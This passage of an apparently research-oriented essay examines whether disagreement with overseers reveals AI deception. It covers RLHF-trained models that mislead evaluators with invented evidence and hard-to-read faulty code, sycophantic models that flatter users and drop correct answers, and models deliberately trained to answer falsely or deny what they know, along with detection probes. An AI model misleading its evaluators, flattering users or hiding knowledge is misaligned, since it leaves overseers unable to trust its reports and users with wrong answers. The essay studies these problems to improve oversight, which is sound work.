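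"Deception" is probably the wrong word for this. The supervisor labeled its examples before the student was trained and never saw the student's answers, so the student could not have given it a false belief. The score measures only where errors occurred. A score of 0.30 would be unremarkable if 30% of the first student's correct answers were on items of this kind.

The students may have made errors where their training was weakest. In one example, a user asks how to steal electricity. The supervisor gave the harmless reply a probability of 43%, so its label was wrong. A strong model trained on correct labels gave it 99%, which is why the researchers counted the item as known. But the student trained on the supervisor's labels gave it only 53%, and adding the conflicting aim lowered this to 30%. The student had barely been right, so a small push could have changed its answer even if it had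 no information about what its supervisor could check.

Yang and colleagues argue that stronger students are more prone to deceive, because the scores grew faster than the share of items that only the strong model knew. Weakly learned answers could also produce that result. The researchers found a similar pattern in students trained without a conflicting aim, but acknowledge that they could not separate deception from the effects of the supervisor's wrong labels. A better test would compare items on which the student was equally confident at first, and vary only whether it had reason to expect a check.

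The pattern matters even if no model is deceiving anyone. If half of the damage from a conflicting aim occurs on questions the supervisor doesn't understand, the supervisor will miss much of it when reviewing the student's answers. A low disagreement rate on the questions the supervisor does understand would also be weak evidence about the others.

### Using one model to check another

If people can't check a model's answers, they could use a second model, but it will miss any mistakes the two share. Suppose each is right on 900 of 1,000 yes/no questions. The checker disagrees with 90 of the model's 100 mistakes if their errors are independent, but with only 45 if their error consistency (κ) is 0.5.

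Goel and colleagues measured how similar models' errors are with an extension of κ. The original measure counts two wrong answers as agreement even when they differ. The extension counts agreement only when both models choose the same option, and it can also use the probabilities they assign to each option. If two models are each right on 70% of ten-option questions, by chance they would both be right on 49% and choose the same wrong answer on another 1%, so their expected agreement is 50%. If they actually choose the same answer on 65% of the questions, their similarity is (0.65 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.30.

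The researchers compared 130 language models on two sets of difficult questions. They grouped the models by accuracy and compared each one only with models in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. These were open models from early 2025 or before, so the overlap may be different today.

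Similarity also biased models that graded other models' answers. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%. A judge from a different developer may still make similar mistakes to the model it grades.

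Across the 12 pairs and 15 tasks, students gained more from training on the labels of supervisors whose errors were less like their own, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Differences in accuracy between student and supervisor explained much of this correlation, which fell to −0.35 after the researchers adjusted for them. Students also learned things from their supervisors that correct labels alone had not taught them. On questions that the supervisor got right and a student trained on correct answers got wrong, the student trained on the supervisor's labels was right 42.2% of the time. Random variation between training runs would explain only about 10%. A student that learned to ignore its supervisor entirely would lose these correct answers.

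A developer choosing one model to check another should therefore measure how much the two models' errors overlap, as well as how accurate the checker is. But models that make different mistakes on questions with known answers may still make the same mistakes on questions nobody can answer.

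## Language models trained to win human approval

In weak-to-strong training, the supervisor never reacts to the student's answers, but developers of chatbots also train on people's reactions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people compare or rate a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and the developer trains the first model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. People mostly approve of correct answers, but they also approve of wrong answers that look correct. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that disagreement will expose deception:

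1. A model rewarded for approval learns which answers people accept.
2. A false answer that people accept causes no disagreement.
3. People may therefore disagree less often with a deceptive model than with an honest one.

The model need not know that its answers are false, as long as training rewarded the false beliefs they produce.

The second step is true when people judge an answer after reading it. It is only partly true for disagreement in the strict sense, because an argument can't influence the answer an expert wrote down before reading it. She will miss a false answer only if she would have given it herself. A model can therefore avoid disagreement either by arguing well for a false answer or by giving the answer people already believe.

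### Training that made wrong answers convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested the first of these. In a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people experienced in this kind of work had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. The researchers already knew which answers and programs were correct, because they had answers from readers without a time limit and an average of 34 tests per programming problem.

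The reading experiments used two reward models. One had learned from users' comparisons of chatbots' answers on the site Chatbot Arena, and the other from people's judgments of arguments in the reading task. The programming experiments rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests. This reward's correlation with people's verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the correlation between one person's verdicts and another's (0.63).

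Accuracy barely changed in any of the three setups, but approval rose in all of them. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | People's verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
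| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

A company that tracked only disputes would have concluded that all three models had improved. In the second row, people's verdicts became so unreliable that reversing them all would have given better results.

Before training, the reading model's arguments sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which exposed the error. After training, its arguments consistently defended one answer, used helpful quotes and included more believable invented evidence, such as economic statistics that convinced one evaluator. The programming model's faulty programs became harder to read and often passed every test that evaluators wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the original model's passed 58.3%, but only the original's failed the evaluators' own tests. Evaluators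 spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they hadn't become careless.

### Flaws in the reading experiment

The reading results are weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF than they appear. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts) reports that the code truncated the passages, leaving 86% to 88% of the examples without enough information to find the answer. The reward model never saw the passage, so it could only reward arguments for sounding right.

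The critics reran the training with the general reward, using a newer model and supplying the full text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they used the newer model with the cut text, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or retrain with the task-specific reward. They also found that about 35% of the prompts in the programming task were cut short. A strict length limit in that task may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. They didn't rerun that experiment.

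Wen and colleagues replied that limited information was realistic, since people often judge answers without checking everything. The critics point out that the original paper never mentions these limits. They are probably right that the reading experiment doesn't show what well-run RLHF does, but it shows what can happen when the reward can't depend on the truth, which is a real concern for questions people can't check.

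Both sides' results suggest basing the reward on better evidence. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness, their models became more accurate and misled people much less often. But this requires having the correct answers, or judges who can find them.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) gives further evidence that approval and misleading language can rise together. In the study, RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%. In a marketplace test, it also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements).

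### Models that side with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when the user is wrong. It removes disagreement even when the model has no persuasive argument. In the earlier example of an expert who is right 75% of the time and a model that is right 90% of the time, the two disagree on 300 of 1,000 cases. If the expert states her view first and the model switches to it in half of those cases, disagreements fall to 150. But the model gives up about 112 correct answers and corrects only about 38 mistakes, so its accuracy falls from 90% to 82.5%.

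Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, challenged a recent model, GPT-5.4-mini, on its answers to factual questions over several turns. Its accuracy under this pressure was 59.6% with no special instructions, 81.9% when it was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, and 8.7% when it was told to put agreement first. With no special instructions, the model also agreed with users' stated opinions about language-technology research 71.7% of the time, compared with 54.8% when it was told to put accuracy first. These agreement rates are harder to interpret because some of the opinions may have been reasonable.

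In a separate test, 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one version of the model. They rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and less trustworthy than the default. A developer who trained on these ratings would have favored a less accurate model. But people were discussing policy rather than the factual questions, so they may have disliked the model's manner more than its accuracy. The openly sycophantic versions didn't get significantly higher ratings than the default.

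### Where sycophancy comes from

The argument starts from the claim that training on approval is to blame, but the evidence for this is mixed. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three collections of human comparisons between answers. People preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. The gap was often largest where agreeing was appropriate, but in Chatbot Arena, the source of Wen and colleagues' general reward, it reached 23.4 points when users made invalid moral claims.

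Much of the sycophancy is present before preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three families of open models after each stage of training. Models that had only learned to imitate example answers already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they had after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

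The kind of sycophancy matters too. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) found that models gave weight to a claim in the question even before any training as assistants, and more weight if the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable person. But those early models largely kept their answers when a user simply objected, while every later version tested was more likely to change its answer. When the objection named another answer, most of the later models abandoned firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones, which looks more like compliance than a reasonable response to new evidence.

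A model can side with users because of patterns in its training text, even if it has not learned to seek approval. This lowers the disagreement rate, even though it is not deception, strictly speaking.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

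The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests before the release, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive response from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

The users' approval was weak evidence that the update was sound, because OpenAI had partly trained the model to win that kind of approval. The experts' doubts were more independent but vague. Nobody had specifically reported sycophancy, and some testers were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, so this case alone can't show how much weight such doubts deserve. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and said it was adding one.

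### Persuasive reasons for wrong answers

Even a wrong answer that contradicts the user may go unchallenged if it comes with a good explanation. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, showed 205 people 40 questions each, with an AI's answer and explanation for every question. Ten of the answers were right and 30 were wrong. The researchers had told a language model to write each explanation in a chosen style, then removed those that seemed least trustworthy. People rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what they had based their rating on.

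In about 65% of the ratings, people said they had relied mainly on the explanation. Their average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The most persuasive explanations tended to resemble expert writing, with a neutral tone and citations or statistics. Flattery and emotional appeals generally worked less well.

People who relied on their own knowledge did trust right answers more than wrong ones, with average trust of 5.76 and 4.47 respectively. But they trusted wrong answers almost as much as people who relied on the explanation did, and the two groups differed almost entirely in how much they trusted right answers. Their knowledge made their approval more informative, but on average they still didn't reject wrong answers.

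This study measured trust, not whether people would have given a different answer. Its model argued for wrong answers because the researchers told it to, so the study shows that a model could prevent disputes this way, but not how often ordinary models do. It also helps explain the DeepMind fact-checking result, in which the AI's reasoning and verdicts made people worse at catching its mistakes.

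### When high agreement is a warning

If deception lowers the disagreement rate, unusually high agreement might be a warning sign. Suppose people dispute 10% of an honest model's answers and 5% of a deceptive model's. Each answer they accept is then slightly more likely to come from the deceptive model, and it multiplies the odds of deception by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. After 100 independent agreements, the odds have grown by:

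(0.95/0.90)^100 ≈ 223

If the chance of deception was 1% at the start, it is now 69%. Each dispute would halve the odds of deception, so 100 cases with five disputes would raise them only about fivefold.

In practice nobody knows the two rates. The table keeps the deceptive model's rate at 5% and changes only the honest model's.

| Disputes with an honest model | Effect of 100 agreements on the odds of deception |
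|---|---|
| 10% | Multiplied by 223 |
| 6% | Multiplied by 2.9 |
| 5% | No change |
| 4% | Divided by 2.8 |
| 1% | Divided by 62 |

An honest model moves down this table as it becomes more accurate, so the same run of agreements can be evidence for or against deception. The run of 100 agreements in the original example is also a reason to doubt the example's assumptions, because it would occur only once in about 170 tries with the deceptive model and once in about 38,000 with the honest one. An honest model with a 1% dispute rate would produce such a run more than a third of the time, so it is a much better explanation unless there was already strong reason to rule it out.

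The agreements also have to be independent. One hurried judge may accept 100 answers for the same bad reason. If the 100 cases fell into ten groups, and the judge always gave every case in a group the same verdict, they would count as only ten agreements, and the factor would fall from 223 to 1.7.

### Asking before the model knows the person's view

A developer can test for sycophancy without knowing the correct answer by asking the same question with and without the user's opinion. If the model chooses B only when the prompt includes "I think the answer is B", it is responding to the user's opinion, whether or not B is right.

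Counting changed answers can understate the effect. Yao and colleagues therefore measure how far the claim moves the model's probabilities:

gap = log(probability of the model's own answer / probability of the suggested answer)

push = gap before the claim − gap after it

Suppose a model first gives its own answer a probability of 60% and B 20%, which is odds of 3 to 1. After the claim, the probabilities are 30% and 40%, so the model switches to B. A more confident model might start at 96% and 2%, or 48 to 1, and end at 12 to 1. It keeps its answer, so a developer who saw only the final answers would miss that the claim divided its odds by four, as it did for the first model.

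The wording of a test question affects how much sycophancy it measures. According to *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026), sycophancy increases as users commit more firmly to a view. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites evidence that presenting a view as a question instead of an assertion changes the measured rate substantially. A neutral question should also leave out stored information about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a matching user profile directly before the same question increased inappropriate agreement by about seven points across 14 models.

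If a model gives everyone the same false answer because most people believe it, asking a neutral question won't reveal the error. Detecting it requires someone who knows more than most people do.

### Comparing what the model tells different people

A model that adapts its answers to please people should contradict itself when they disagree with each other. Suppose two experts answer the same yes/no questions independently and differ on 20% of them. Each then tells the model her view in a separate conversation, and the model ends up disagreeing with each expert on only 5%. If it had given both the same answers, its two disagreement rates would have to add up to at least 20%. The shortfall gives a minimum:

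share of questions with different answers ≥ 20% − 5% − 5% = 10%

This kind of high agreement justifies suspicion even without an answer key or an assumption about how often people dispute honest models. The model might still be honestly deferring to the experts, since an expert's view is evidence. Random variation between conversations could also make the answers differ, but it would not tend to make them match each expert's view.

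A developer can also compare how accurately the model answers experts and novices. The users should state no opinion, and the questions should have known answers, so that a simpler explanation for a novice doesn't count as an error. More mistakes with novices, especially mistakes that novices like and experts would catch, are evidence that the model adapts to what people can check. This concern is realistic because *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) found that training on simulated users' feedback could produce harmful behavior aimed at particular users. However, a model may also give novices worse answers because it has learned to imitate conversations among novices.

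### Checking accepted answers later

Wen and colleagues detected the misleading answers only because they had tests that the evaluators had not seen and verdicts from people with more time. A developer can do the same on a small scale by sending a random sample of accepted answers to better-informed judges. These judges should work from the original material and, like the panels that review answer keys, record their own answers before judging the model's.

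A small sample of accepted answers is enough to find errors if they are common. In the reading task with the general reward, about half of the trained model's answers were wrong, and people accepted about 70% of the wrong ones, so roughly 35% of all its answers were both wrong and accepted. Rechecking 20 accepted answers would have found at least seven errors on average, while rechecking disputed answers would have found none of the errors people had accepted. If only 1% of accepted answers were wrong, the developer would need to check about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

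### Models built to answer falsely

Researchers can also build models that answer falsely under known conditions, then test whether a method detects the false answers. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the question and to make a particular mistake when the name was Bob. In the addition task, a model given Bob's name called a sum true if its first digit was one too high, so it accepted 45 + 31 = 86.

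The researchers then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to predict the correct answers in Alice's cases. They tested the probes on Bob's cases. If a model works out the right answer before giving a wrong one, a probe may still find the right answer in its activations. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between following Bob's false answers and following the truth. When trained only on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest, it recovered 75%. On those hard questions, it would score a true statement above a false one only about 79% of the time.

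A developer could compare a probe's answer with the model's stated answer and send any conflicts to a better-informed judge. Mallen and colleagues point out that a probe can help even if it is no more accurate than people, as long as it makes different mistakes. They also tried an anomaly detector that learned the normal pattern of probe readings from Alice's easy questions, without seeing any false answers. Given one hard question from each version, it rated Bob's as more unusual 95% of the time. Part of this result may be due to the change of name rather than the false answer.

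These tests may not work on models that learned to mislead people through ordinary training. Wen and colleagues tried a probing method that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on their model trained to win human approval. The probe may have failed because the model wrote faulty programs without representing them internally as faulty.

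Later probes cover more kinds of falsehood. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes trained on a very diverse set of false statements were highly effective at detecting models' lies about a hidden goal, where earlier probes had failed. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on one type of truth did poorly on sycophantic lies, while a probe trained on all the types did well. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) notes that some earlier probes often wrongly flagged fiction and role-play as deceptive.

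Some tests need no access to a model's activations. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. The most effective way to uncover the fact was to write the beginning of the model's reply and let the model complete it. The researchers could tell when this worked because they knew what each model was hiding. A developer testing an ordinary model would have to check whether the completed reply revealed a hidden belief or was just a plausible continuation of the words supplied.
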